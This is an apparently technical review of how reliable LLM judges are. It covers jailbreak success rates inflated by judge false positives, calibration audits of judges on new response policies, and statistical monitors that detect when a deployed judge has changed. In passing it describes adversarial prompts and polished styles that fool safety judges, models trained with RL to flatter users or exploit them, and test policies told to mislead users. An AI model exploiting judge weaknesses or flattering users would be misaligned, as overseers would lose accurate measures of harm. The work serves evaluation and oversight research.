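Here p is the share of judges that flag the answer. Four matching verdicts give a concordance of 1, a three-to-one split gives 0.19, and a tie gives 0. For several requests, average concordance was close to 1 but the judges were consistently wrong.

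The StrongREJECT filter makes all these results look worse than they would in ordinary use. Suppose 1,000 answers consist of 800 plain refusals, 150 evasive or confused but harmless answers, and 50 harmful ones. A judge that recognises every refusal and guesses on the rest is right on 900 answers, or 90%. If researchers remove the refusals, the same judge's accuracy falls to 50%.

However, removing refusals does not always have this effect. Mu's second set also had no refusals and 22% successes, yet the two best judges were right on 95.2% and 93.0% of it. Both used a recent 27-billion-parameter model, while the four judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* date from 2024. Age can't be the whole explanation, because the HarmBench classifier came third on Mu's set. A more likely cause is that StrongREJECT had already misjudged every harmless answer in the *Coin Flip* data, and answers that one judge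 gets wrong, others often get wrong too. *Coin Flip* is strong evidence that many such answers exist, but it does not measure how often these judges would be wrong across everything a model writes.

### What unusual text does to a verdict

Adversarial prompts can lead a model to produce garbled or improbable text. A judge trained on fluent answers may have learned to tell ordinary compliance from ordinary refusal by cues such as an eager opening, numbered steps or words from the topic of the request. If it relies on these cues, it will flag an answer that has all of them even if the answer then trails off into generic or broken text. It may also miss harmful content that sits among fragments resembling a refusal or an unrelated task. *JADES* (2025), which introduced the most accurate judge in Mu's comparison, attributes errors by judges that give one overall verdict to distracting text carried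 over from the prompt.

Style alone can have a similar effect. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues found in *Know Thy Judge* (2025) that style changes that left the harm in an answer intact could raise a judge's false-negative rate (the share of harmful answers it misses) by as much as 0.24. This is a case of conditional shift. But distorted text is probably not the only cause of the judging errors in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, since plain requests produced some of the hardest answers to judge for Llama 3.1 8B.

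### How a success rate of 5% becomes 24%

Even a judge with stable error rates can produce a misleading success rate. Suppose its sensitivity is 90%, its false-positive rate is 20%, and a model gives one answer to each of 1,000 requests, 50 of them harmful. The judge flags 45 of the harmful answers and 190 of the 950 harmless ones, so the published success rate is 23.5% when the true rate is 5%. The correction that Lee and colleagues recommend, solved for the share of answers flagged, gives the general formula:

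reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

The table applies the same judge to models with different true rates. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are harmful.

| True success rate | Reported rate | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55.0% | 85.0% | 82% |
| 20% | 34.0% | 82.0% | 53% |
| 5% | 23.5% | 80.5% | 19% |
| 1% | 20.7% | 80.1% | 4% |

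As harmful answers become rarer, accuracy approaches the judge's specificity of 80%. To avoid this dependence on the mix of harmful and harmless answers, *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing judges by the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 85% in every row.

If a developer cut the true rate from 5% to 1%, the reported rate would fall by less than three percentage points. A new adversarial method could also appear more effective, without producing any more harm, by raising the judge's false-positive rate. An increase from 20% to 30% would raise the reported rate from 23.5% to 33%.

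Repeated attempts make false positives much more damaging, because a request usually counts as a success if the judge flags any answer to it. A judge with a 0.1% false-positive rate and independent errors has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 1,000 harmless answers (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, the method that tried thousands of altered requests had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for false positives.

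In Mu's results, a judge from the benchmark JailbreakBench was 85.5% accurate on the set with few successes, but its precision was 64.7%. These and the other published percentages imply that it flagged 85 answers, 30 of them wrongly. The measured success rate can also change with the judge when the answers stay the same. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) report that this variation reaches 33% in either direction for a popular testing tool. Most of the tool's default judges follow simple rules such as keyword matching, so this range may overstate the difference between two language-model judges.

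A stricter judge makes the opposite error. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranking of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI, whose judge flagged an answer as harmful only if three automated checks all passed. Measured against 600 human labels, the judge had a false-positive rate of 2.3% but missed 23.6% of harmful answers. At those rates, it would flag 6% of answers if 5% were harmful, and 39% if 50% were. The error rates also varied by subject. The judge missed 33% of harmful answers in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity, and its false-positive rate was 7.6% for chemical threats and below 3% elsewhere. These figures may somewhat overstate the judge's accuracy, because the team re-examined only the labels that disagreed with it. None of the labelled answers came from Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Grok 4.5, which are also in the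 ranking.

### Four remedies

Schwinn and colleagues propose multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision. In the 5% example, 23.5% × 19% gives 4.5%, which is slightly below the true rate only because the judge missed some harmful answers. However, precision depends on the true rate. A team that had measured precision on a dataset where half the answers were harmful would multiply by 82% and report a success rate of 19%. The correction works when the team has human labels for the particular model and method, but then the accuracy comes from those labels, not from reliability measured elsewhere.

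Another proposal is to collect several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. If precision is 22% and errors are independent, at least one of ten flagged answers will be harmful 92% of the time (1 − 0.78¹⁰). But errors on the same request are unlikely to be independent, because a judge that mistakes a model's usual evasive reply for a harmful answer may make the same mistake all ten times.

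ReliableBench, one of two data sets the researchers also released, keeps only the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate. This raises the judges' average accuracy to 70%, from a baseline that the paper gives as 57% in one place and 53% in another. The researchers chose these requests using the same labels they used to measure accuracy, so 70% is probably somewhat optimistic. It is also still low, since a judge with 70% sensitivity and specificity would report a true rate of 5% as 32%. Dropping the other 59 requests also changes what the benchmark measures, because it may exclude serious harms that are hard to judge.

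JudgeStressTest instead collects 971 answers on which at most one of the four judges matched the human label. It gives developers a hard test for new judges, but a good result would not show how a judge performs on a model or method outside the data. The four proposals mainly help teams detect and measure an existing judge's errors. None of them makes the judge more accurate on unfamiliar answers.

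### A judge that kept pace with annotators

Judges can retain more of their reliability on the outputs of newly trained models. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) used reinforcement learning to train 11 chat models on conversations with simulated users, some of whom rewarded answers that encouraged a harmful habit or flattered their politics. GPT-4.1 mini rated how harmfully each answer exploited the user. To check these ratings, the three researchers rated 150 answers themselves, 50 from each of three settings, without knowing the model, the training step or the judge's score. Answers from late in training were three times as likely to be sampled.

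The judge and one human annotator were each compared with the average of the other two annotators, with each of the three people held out in turn. The judge's alpha was 0.786 and the held-out annotator's was 0.807. Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the answers, was 0.831 for the judge and 0.822 for the annotator, so the judge ranked answers about as well as a person did.

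The judge was less accurate about the level of harm. On a five-point scale, people rated answers in the general-advice setting 3.3 on average, while the judge rated them 2.5. In the therapy setting the averages were 2.1 and 1.7, and for political questions they were nearly equal. Eshuijs and colleagues argue that a constant offset cancels out in their main measure, the difference in harm between answers to users who reward bad advice and answers to users who don't. That is correct if the offset is the same for both groups, but only 8 of the 150 answers went to users who don't reward bad advice. The offset was also larger for general advice than for therapy, where answers were less harmful, which suggests that it may not be constant.

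The sampling helps explain why this judge did so much better than those in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Eshuijs and colleagues deliberately included a wide range of harm scores, which makes ranking easier. Schwinn and colleagues kept only answers that one judge had scored as harmful, which narrows the range and concentrates the difficult cases. The published figures for the 150 ratings combine all training steps, so they do not show whether agreement fell during training. The rewards used in training came from a different judge, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers compared its scores only with those of another language model, not with human ratings, and the two agreed poorly.

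## Testing a judge on each new response policy

Eshuijs and colleagues rated answers from the models they had trained, so they could see how far their judge's scores were from human ratings. *Causal Judge Evaluation*, by Eddie Landesberg and Manjari Narayan, makes this kind of check part of every evaluation. A team calibrates a judge on answers from one policy (a model together with its instructions) and applies that calibration to another policy. It then collects some reference labels on the new policy's answers and tests whether the calibration still holds. Even with the same prompts, a new policy can cause a conditional shift by writing in a style that the judge overrates.

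### From judge score to expected label

The team takes a random sample of the first policy's answers, gets a reference label between 0 and 1 for each, and fits a non-decreasing map from judge score to label. The usual method, isotonic regression, sorts the answers by judge score. Where labels fall as scores rise, it pools the neighbouring answers and gives each one their average label. Suppose four answers with scores of 60, 70, 80 and 90 have labels of 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9. The map gives the middle two 0.65 each and leaves the other labels unchanged. Pooling keeps the overall average at 0.675, so the mapped scores always match the labels on average in the sample used to fit the map.

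If a judge favours long answers whatever their quality, the same score should count for less on a long answer than on a short one. To account for this, Landesberg and Narayan first fit a smooth function of score and length, rank the answers by its value, and then fit the increasing map to those ranks.

The map has no data outside the range of scores in the labelled sample. If the lowest-scoring labelled answers averaged 0.4, every answer with a lower score also gets 0.4, however bad it is.

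### Why the mean residual is the bias

For each newly labelled answer, the residual is the difference between the label and the mapped score:

residual = reference label − mapped score

The average of a difference is the difference of the averages. Over all of the new policy's answers, therefore,

mean residual = average reference label − average mapped score = true average quality − estimated average quality

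This holds for any map and any judge. If the mean residual is −0.10, the estimate of the policy's average quality is too high by exactly 0.10. The only uncertainty comes from estimating the mean residual on a sample. That sample must be random and separate from the labels used to fit the map. Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 labels for each policy. If the sample mean differs significantly from zero, they advise recalibrating on the new policy's answers or making no claim about its average quality.

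They also mention the easier option of adding the mean residual to the team's estimate, though they don't recommend it as a default. If the sample from the new policy is random, this removes the bias in the average, however badly the map has failed. It doesn't correct errors specific to individual answers, because it shifts every score by the same amount, so it would be a poor repair for a judge that supplies rewards in training.

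Passing the test is weaker evidence than it may sound. An example on an earlier page for the *Causal Judge Evaluation* (*CJE*) software shows a pass on 48 labels, with a mean error of 0.007 and an interval from −0.05 to 0.06. That result is compatible with a bias of five points on a 100-point scale. A test that looks only for a significant difference is also easier to pass with fewer labels. The current *CJE* documentation sensibly adds "inconclusive" as a possible outcome alongside pass and fail.

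### Five policies on the same prompts

The main experiment used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chat models. The base policy, which supplied the labels for the map, was Llama 3.3 70B with an instruction to be a helpful assistant. Three other policies were ordinary variations:

- the same model and instruction with a different random seed
- the larger Llama 3.1 405B
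- the 70B model with an instruction to imagine parallel universes and choose the answer that would most improve the user's life

The fifth policy was instructed to deliberately confuse and mislead the user. GPT-4.1 nano judged every answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

The three ordinary variations passed the mean residual test. The unhelpful policy failed, with a mean residual of −0.31, so the mapped scores overstated its quality by 31 points out of 100. The judge may have been too generous to misleading answers, but a shortage of labels could also have contributed. A base policy with ordinary instructions produces few answers this bad, so there is little data for mapping very low scores to quality. In a smaller experiment on code, Landesberg and Narayan found that 31% of the answers from a deliberately buggy policy scored below the base policy's tenth percentile, and they attribute the failure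 in that experiment to the shortage of labels.

For the policies other than the unhelpful one, the 95% intervals around the calibrated estimates contained the true average about 95% of the time, while intervals around raw judge scores never did. These figures therefore measure the method's accuracy only where the calibration carried over.

Auditing every policy reduces the savings from using a judge, but not by much at these prices. In the paper's example, labelling all 25,000 answers costs $55, while labelling 250 answers from the base policy and having the judge score everything costs $4.05. Auditing the other four policies with 50 to 200 labels each would add $0.44 to $1.76 in total. Labelling everything would still cost nine to twelve times as much. Human labels would cost far more than the labels used here.

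### Labels from GPT-5, physicians and unit tests

The reference labels on Chatbot Arena came from GPT-5, not people. GPT-5 received the same grading prompt as the judge, and OpenAI developed both models. If both models overrate confident or flattering answers, the residual will be near zero and the test will pass, even though people would rate those answers lower. The documentation for *CJE* describes the experiment as "a model-reference study, not human validation". The three passes show that scores from a small model can stand in for scores from a larger one when the policy changes modestly.

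A separate check used physicians' grades on 29,511 records from the medical benchmark HealthBench. GPT-4o mini's ratings were too high by 24.5 percentage points on average and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 13.0. Calibrating on 5% of the physicians' grades brought the estimates within 1.4 to 2.1 points of the result from all the grades. The check was a single retrospective run that used the same body of records for calibration and testing. The result supports calibrating against experts, but the check did not test whether the calibration carries over to a new policy.

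The code experiment avoids the problem of a fallible reference by using unit tests to check whether each program was correct. GPT-4o wrote the base policy's programs, and 87.4% of them passed. GPT-4o mini judged how likely each program was to pass.

| Policy | Programs passing their tests | Change from base | Audit result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, expert instructions | 87.2% | −0.002 | Passed |
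| GPT-4o, minimal instructions | 87.4% | 0 | Passed |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.9% | −0.065 | Failed, mean residual −0.065 |
| Deliberately buggy | 56.0% | −0.314 | Failed, mean residual −0.280 |

Landesberg and Narayan attribute the third result to self-preference, since GPT-4o mini was judging its own programs. The figures suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the judge could barely tell working code from broken code. Such a judge would miss most of the drop in pass rate for any weaker policy, even without favouritism. The residual for GPT-4o mini equals the whole drop in its pass rate, so the mapped scores placed it level with the base policy. For the buggy policy, the mapped scores showed a drop of only about 0.03, when the actual drop was 0.31. Elsewhere in the paper, Landesberg and Narayan report that sensitivity plus specificity minus one was only 0.05 for code correctness, where guessing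 would give zero.

A judge that gives every answer the same score would pass the audit on any policy whose average quality matches the base policy's, because the map turns that score into the base policy's average quality. On any other policy, the mean residual equals the entire change in average quality. Both policies that passed in the code experiment were about as good as the base policy, so their passes are weak evidence that the judge could track a real improvement or decline. Preference-based training is supposed to change quality, so a team that plans to rely on a judge for policies trained this way should also check that its scores separate good answers from bad ones.

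### When a ranking survives a failed audit

A level claim gives a policy's average quality, such as 0.72. A ranking claim says only which of two policies is better. For policies A and B,

true gap = estimated gap + (mean residual of A − mean residual of B)

If the judge overrates both policies equally, both estimates are too high, but the residuals cancel in the comparison, so the gap and the ranking are correct. If the residuals differ, the ranking inverts when their difference is larger than the estimated gap and has the opposite sign. Suppose the estimates are 0.78 for A and 0.74 for B, and the mean residuals are −0.07 and −0.01 because the judge scores A's flattering style too highly. The true averages are 0.71 and 0.73, so B is better.

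The unhelpful policy on Chatbot Arena still ranked last despite its residual of −0.31. Landesberg and Narayan give its corrected value as about 0.48, against roughly 0.75 for the others, but 0.48 was probably the uncorrected estimate. If it were the corrected value, the original estimate would have been 0.79 and the policy would have ranked first. That would get four of the ten pairs of policies wrong, yet even the raw judge scores put 90.9% of pairs in the right order. If 0.48 was the uncorrected estimate, the policy's true average was about 0.17, and the ranking survived because the judge would have had to overrate the policy by almost 0.6 to reverse it. Developers more often compare two versions of a product that differ by a few points, where a small difference in residuals is enough to reverse the ranking.

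The experiment also shows that a judge can rank policies fairly well while estimating their average quality poorly. The raw judge ordered 90.9% of pairs correctly, compared with the 70% expected from spotting the unhelpful policy and guessing on the other six pairs, but its estimated averages had a typical error of 0.083. Calibrating on scores alone cut that error to 0.022 but raised the share of correctly ordered pairs only to 91.8%. Adding response length raised that share to 94.4% but increased the typical error slightly, to 0.026.

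A confidence interval doesn't show whether a judge's calibration has been tested on the policy being evaluated. In a made-up example in the *CJE* documentation, a production model has ten human labels and a candidate replacement has none, so the candidate's estimate uses the production model's calibration. The estimate is 0.824 (interval 0.766 to 0.882) for the candidate and 0.786 (0.696 to 0.876) for the production model. The candidate's estimate looks more precise because its interval assumes that the borrowed calibration is right. A calibration error of 0.038 in the candidate's favour would account for its whole lead.

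Sood (2026) argues that absolute scales can drift between prompts, domains and versions of a judge, and proposes estimating how often one policy's answer would beat another's on a random prompt instead of estimating average scores. This method also needs a labelled sample to calibrate the judge's preferences, and a higher win rate doesn't always mean higher average quality. For example, a policy that wins on 60% of prompts by 0.05 and loses on the other 40% by 0.20 has the higher win rate, but its average quality is 0.05 lower.

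### Errors that cancel in the mean

The mean residual can be zero even when the judge is wrong about every kind of prompt. Suppose half of the prompts ask for code and half for personal advice. The judge overrates the new policy's code by 0.10 and underrates its advice by 0.10, so the residuals average zero and the audit passes. If the product's users later send 80% coding prompts, the estimate will be too high by 0.06, although neither the policy nor the judge has changed.

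The consequences are worse if the judge's scores serve as rewards. Training acts on individual answers, so the policy would receive too much reward for its code and too little for its advice, even if the overall average were correct. Results on HealthBench suggest that averages can hide large differences. According to an earlier package page for *Causal Judge Evaluation*, the two judges disagreed by up to 73 percentage points on particular categories of criteria, several times the difference between their average errors.

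Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge this limit. They propose computing the mean residual separately for subgroups, or for ten bands of judge scores, which would expose the errors in the example above. But 100 labels spread over ten bands leave only about ten in each, and a team can only divide the answers by features it has recorded.

### Correcting a pass rate from two error rates

Many judges give only a verdict of good or bad. For these, the correction that Lee and colleagues recommend comes from rearranging the earlier formula for a reported success rate. Let θ be the true share of good answers. With the false-positive rate written as one minus specificity, collecting the terms in θ gives

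share accepted = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ + (1 − specificity)

Subtracting the last term from both sides and dividing by sensitivity + specificity − 1 gives θ, if the judge does better than guessing.

The share of good answers in the calibration set appears nowhere in this derivation. The correction therefore stays unbiased if that share changes and the two error rates do not, unlike a map from scores to quality. (Strictly, this is true when the error rates are known. Estimating them from a finite sample adds a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows.)

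The assumption that error rates stay constant fails if the new policy's style misleads the judge. For example, if a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and 60% of a policy's answers are good, the judge accepts 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.62 of all its answers. The correction then recovers the true rate, (0.62 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.60. If a new version of the policy is no better but its bad answers are more polished, the judge's specificity might fall to 0.6, and it would accept 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.70. A team that still assumes a specificity of 0.8 would calculate (0.70 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.71. It would report an 11-point improvement when the policy had not improved, and its corrected figure of 0.71 would be further from the true 0.60 than the raw 0.70.

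Lee and colleagues recognise this weakness and name response length, style and type of prompt as possible causes. They suggest estimating the error rates separately for short and long answers, correcting within each group and combining the results. That would help with a change in length, but not with a style that the calibration set doesn't contain. Fiedler found that Mistral Large's error rates on biology questions differed sharply between two answering models, which suggests that the assumption can fail even without a deliberate change of style.

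In their own test on real data, they used GPT-4.1 mini to estimate the win rates of six models on Chatbot Arena, with human votes as reference labels. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. However, they calibrated the judge separately for each model, by randomly splitting that model's comparisons into calibration and test sets. The test therefore doesn't show how often estimates fail when they rely on error rates from another model.

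The intervals were also wide, at 0.18 to 0.27 from end to end. Lee and colleagues examined when the correction is more precise than averaging the same number of human labels from the test data without the judge. If half of the answers are good and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% under their formula. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 was among those closer to it. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

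### Different corrections for different shifts

Landesberg and Narayan compared their increasing map with the sensitivity–specificity correction on 9,999 pairs of Chatbot Arena answers, using the same judge and the same number of labels. Both methods gave reliable 95% intervals, but the typical error was 0.004 for the map and 0.061 for the correction, even with the best threshold for turning scores into verdicts. The correction has a larger error because it uses only which side of the threshold each score falls on, while the map uses the whole score. The correction also divides by a number well below one, which magnifies sampling errors.

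The map did better in that comparison because the calibration and test data had the same share of good answers. When Landesberg and Narayan varied that share, the map was biased by up to 0.14, as described earlier. The choice of method therefore depends on what has changed. The next table extends the example above, and its last column uses the simplest possible map. This map replaces each "accept" with 0.87 and each "reject" with 0.16, the shares of accepted and rejected answers in the calibration set that were good.

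| Policy | True share good | Share accepted | Sensitivity–specificity correction | Map from verdict to quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration policy | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Worse answers, same error rates | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| New style, specificity down to 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The correction is exact when only the quality of the answers changes. When a change in style misleads the judge, both methods are wrong, and the map happens to be closer because it pulls every estimate towards the calibration policy's average. A team that sees only the share of answers accepted can't tell which change has occurred.

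New labels on the new policy's answers can distinguish them, but how reliably depends on which statistic the team computes. Suppose it labels 100 random answers in the new style. The mean residual of the map is about −0.06 with a standard error of 0.04, so a test at the 5% level would detect the problem only about a quarter of the time. This is partly because the map now overrates accepted answers and slightly underrates rejected ones, and these errors partly cancel in the mean. Testing the false-positive rate directly would detect the change about four times in five. About 40 of the 100 answers are bad, and the judge accepts 16 of those on average, compared with the 8 implied by its old specificity.

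## A judge replaced while it monitors a product

Many companies keep a judge scoring a product's answers after release, and an alarm goes off if the average score falls. Landesberg and Narayan kept the judge fixed and changed the policy, but in a deployed system the judge can change too. It is often a hosted model that the provider may update without notice, and a colleague may also edit its instructions. A falling score can then mean that the product has become worse or that the judge has become stricter. A team that guesses wrong may withdraw a product that still works well or dismiss a real decline.

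Yitao Li, a different author from the Li of *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, proposes a way to tell the two apart in *Who Drifted* (2026).

### One monitor for the product and one for the judge

The product monitor uses two judges. A cheap one (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) scores every answer, and a stronger one (Gemini 3.1 Pro) scores a sample of about 30%. The monitor uses the differences between their scores on that sample to correct the cheap judge's scores. This resembles the mean-residual correction, except that the strong judge replaces a person as the reference. Li monitors each combination of quality and topic separately, such as the helpfulness of creative writing, because an overall average can hide a decline in one topic. In one simulation, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline in a single topic at any of three sampling rates.

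The anchor monitor follows the judge. Before monitoring begins, the team sets aside an anchor set of answers with human labels. After every fifth product answer, the current strong judge re-scores one randomly chosen anchor. With scores and labels on a scale from 0 to 1, the monitor computes

gap = (judge score − human label + 1) / 2

A gap of 0.5 means the judge and the person agree, and a smaller gap means the judge is stricter. The baseline is the original judge's average gap over the whole anchor set. The anchors and their labels stay the same, so any change in the average gap must come from the judge and not from a decline in the product.

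The human labels enter the baseline and the current average in the same way and cancel out, so the monitor in effect compares the new judge's average score with the old judge's. The team needs the labels after an alarm, to find out which judge's scores are closer to people's.

### Betting that the judge has changed

To decide when the gap has moved too far, Li uses an e-process, which works like the running wealth of a gambler. The gambler starts with 1 and places a stake λ before each re-score. A bet that the judge has become stricter multiplies the wealth by

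e = 1 + λ × (baseline − gap)

The matching bet on a more lenient judge uses gap − baseline. The stake may depend only on earlier gaps, and a cap on the stake keeps the wealth from falling below zero.

If the judge has not changed, the gap equals the baseline on average, so e averages 1 whatever the stake, and no betting strategy can make the expected wealth grow. Even if the gambler plans to stop on reaching 100, the expected wealth is still 1, so at most one unchanged stream in 100 can ever reach that level. This bound, known as Ville's inequality, covers the whole life of the stream. The chance of a false alarm therefore stays within the bound even if the team checks the wealth after every re-score and stops whenever it likes.

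Li runs ten bets at once, because the judge could become stricter or more lenient on each of five rated qualities. An overall false-alarm rate of 10% leaves 1% for each bet, which sets the threshold:

alarm threshold = 2 × number of qualities / accepted false-alarm rate = 2 × 5 / 0.1 = 100

The table follows a made-up bet on a stricter judge, with a baseline of 0.5 and a constant stake of 1.

| Human label | Judge score | Gap | e | Wealth |
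|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 1.125 | 1.13 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.875 | 0.98 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 1.250 | 1.23 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 1.125 | 1.38 |

Four re-scores are weak evidence. If the wealth kept growing at the same average rate, it would pass 100 on the 57th re-score, after about 285 product answers. The opposite bet, that the judge is more lenient, would have reduced the wealth to 0.65 after these four re-scores.

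Li compares the e-process with a rolling z-test, which checks after every re-score whether the recent average gap differs significantly from the baseline. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one grows over a long stream. The z-test raised an alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing changed. When the judge did change, 16 of the z-test's 60 alarms came before the change. The e-process raised false alarms in 2 of 60 unchanged streams. An older method, the Page–Hinkley test, also kept false alarms low after calibration on unchanged streams, but it detected a subtle change of judge in only 8% of runs.

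### Waiting for the anchors

A stricter judge also lowers the scores in the product monitor, so one change can set off both alarms. Li uses a guard window of W answers to decide between them:

- **None:** neither alarm has sounded.
- **Judge:** the anchor alarm has sounded, and it came before any product alarm or no more than W answers after one.
- **System:** the product alarm has sounded, and no anchor alarm came before it or within the next W answers.

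Suppose W is 300 and the product alarm sounds at answer 700. If the anchor alarm sounds at answer 900, the verdict is "judge". If it has not sounded by answer 1,000, the verdict is "system". A longer window delays the response to real declines.

The window helps only if the anchor alarm goes off soon enough. In one test, Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 and set W to 50. With 200 anchors and a re-score after every fifth answer, the drop was correctly attributed to the judge in all 60 runs. With 50 anchors and a re-score after every twentieth answer, the median delay before the anchor alarm rose from 120 to 420 answers, and the drop was wrongly attributed to the product in 48 of the 60 runs.

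How often the anchors are re-scored probably matters more than how many there are, because each re-score is one observation regardless of the set's size. In another test with 200 anchors throughout, re-scoring after every fifth answer instead of every twentieth cut the median delay from 830 answers to 430. A more sensitive product monitor needs a faster anchor monitor. As Li sampled more product answers without changing the anchors, the share of judge changes blamed on the product rose from 3% to 33%.

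### Two changes of judge on two kinds of answers

For the main experiments, Li collected scores for 1,498 assistant answers from the HelpSteer2 data set, which includes human ratings of five qualities. Li used these scores to simulate streams of 1,200 answers in which the judge changed after answer 300. The version change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The strict-prompt change kept the same model but gave it new instructions to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. Li repeated the experiments on 1,498 summaries of Reddit posts, rated on four qualities, without adjusting any settings.

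| Change of judge | Correct verdicts, assistant answers | Correct verdicts, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Version change | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Strict prompt, guard window 50 | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Strict prompt, guard window 300 | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

The abstract gives the last result as 240 of 240, but the detailed results cover two sets of 60 runs.

The version change was a move to a smaller model rather than a minor update, although it shifted average scores by no more than 0.072. Detection took a median of 498 answers. The change was not attributed to the product in any run, but this is weak evidence for the guard-window rule because the new judge was mostly more lenient and the product monitor reacts only to falling scores. The 60 detections seem to include two alarms raised before the change, since a separate comparison that counts only later alarms gives a detection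 rate of 97%.

The strict prompt is a harder test because it pushes the product's scores down. It lowered scores more on summaries than on assistant answers, so the anchors reacted sooner, after a median of 205 answers compared with 370 on assistant answers, which explains the better results on summaries. In half of the 120 runs on each data set, the product also declined, and Li counts "judge" as the correct verdict there too. These runs account for 53 of the 110 correct verdicts on assistant answers. Distrusting a product alarm after the judge has changed is reasonable, but the real decline stays hidden until the team checks the new judge and scores the product again.

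When only the product got worse, the monitors gave the correct verdict in 41 of 60 runs on assistant answers and 56 of 60 on summaries.

Li expresses cost as a fraction of the price of having the strong judge score every answer. The cheap judge adds 0.125, the 30% sample 0.30 and the anchors 0.20. In practice, the total was roughly 0.64 with a guard window of 50, and 0.68 to 0.71 with the window of 300 that produced 110 correct verdicts. A cheaper arrangement cost 0.21, but its product monitor caught only 5% of declines and its sparse anchors caught 7% of version changes. None of these fractions includes the cost of human labels. At the study's prices, the strong judge costs $1.56 per thousand answers, so labelling the anchors is probably the larger expense unless the product has heavy traffic.

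### Changes that an average can miss

The anchor monitor detects only changes in the average gap. Opposite errors can cancel in that average, as they can in the mean residual, so a new judge could rank many answers differently without setting off an alarm.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) looked for such changes by having old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The shifts below are in standard deviations of the scores.

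| New version | Average shift on anchors | Average shift on other proposals | Change in the top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

Some of the turnover in the top 30% would have occurred without a new version, because these judges do not give identical scores every time. But the new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. A team that saw only the average would conclude that the judge had become more lenient and might subtract the difference, but no adjustment can rank proposals with identical scores. The model's written comments still differed between proposals. The failure depended on the task, because the model still distinguished good from bad when reviewing code, and on the wording of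 the instructions, because a paraphrase partly restored the spread of scores.

The Gemma result shows a risk in how teams choose anchors. Half of the 48 anchors were proposals picked for being clean or flawed. The measured shift on those proposals was almost three times as large as on other proposals, where the true shift may have been zero.

Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 calls on anchors before a new judge goes into use. If most scores are the same, they advise against using the judge. If the order has changed by more than repeated scoring would explain, they recommend re-scoring old answers with the new judge. If only the average has moved, recalibration is enough. They set the thresholds after seeing some of their data, though the rule then gave the matching diagnosis for two later pairs of hosted models.

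Fewer anchors can be enough to detect a shift in the average. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, compared successive versions of judges that graded school essays. All five version changes shifted the average score, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Re-scoring the same 20 essays would reliably detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest would take about 100. Comparing each essay's old and new scores removes the variation between essays, which Li's randomly chosen anchors leave in. Teams should store the old judge's scores in advance, because a provider may withdraw access to the judge, as one did during Sunkavalli's study.

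A newer judge is not necessarily more accurate either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found no significant difference in accuracy between successive MiniMax releases in any of nine comparisons. In most of these, the judge chose between two answers, and Zheng and colleagues (2023) had expected such choices to vary less than absolute scores when the judge changes. But judges with the same accuracy can still make different mistakes, so a team can't assume that two similarly accurate judges are interchangeable.

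### Old anchors and new answers

Frozen anchors can detect when a judge has changed, but not when an unchanged judge agrees less with people because it is receiving new kinds of answers. *PromptOps* (2026) calls the second problem "judge drift", while Li uses that term for a change in the judge itself.

If a product starts adding invented references that the judge rewards, as in the earlier example, its average score may stay the same while its quality falls. The anchors contain no invented references, so neither alarm sounds and the verdict is "none". The opposite mistake occurs if the product switches to shorter answers that people like equally well but the judge scores 0.15 lower. The product alarm sounds while the anchors stay steady, so the verdict is "system", although the product is no worse. That verdict is evidence that the judge hasn't changed, but it doesn't show that the judge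 scores the new answers correctly.

Li's experiments could not reveal this problem because the strong judge's own scores determined what counted as a decline in the product. Re-scoring more often would not help either, since it only repeats the same test on the same answers.

Replacing old anchors with recent answers helps only if the team checks the size of the judge's gap from human labels as well as changes in that gap. Li suggests refreshing the labels from time to time in case human standards change. But if the current judge's gap on the new anchors becomes the new baseline, any error it already makes on them will never set off an alarm. To measure the size of the gap, the team needs fresh human labels on current answers, as in weekly samples from a deployed product or on-policy audits during training.

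### A product that outgrows its judge

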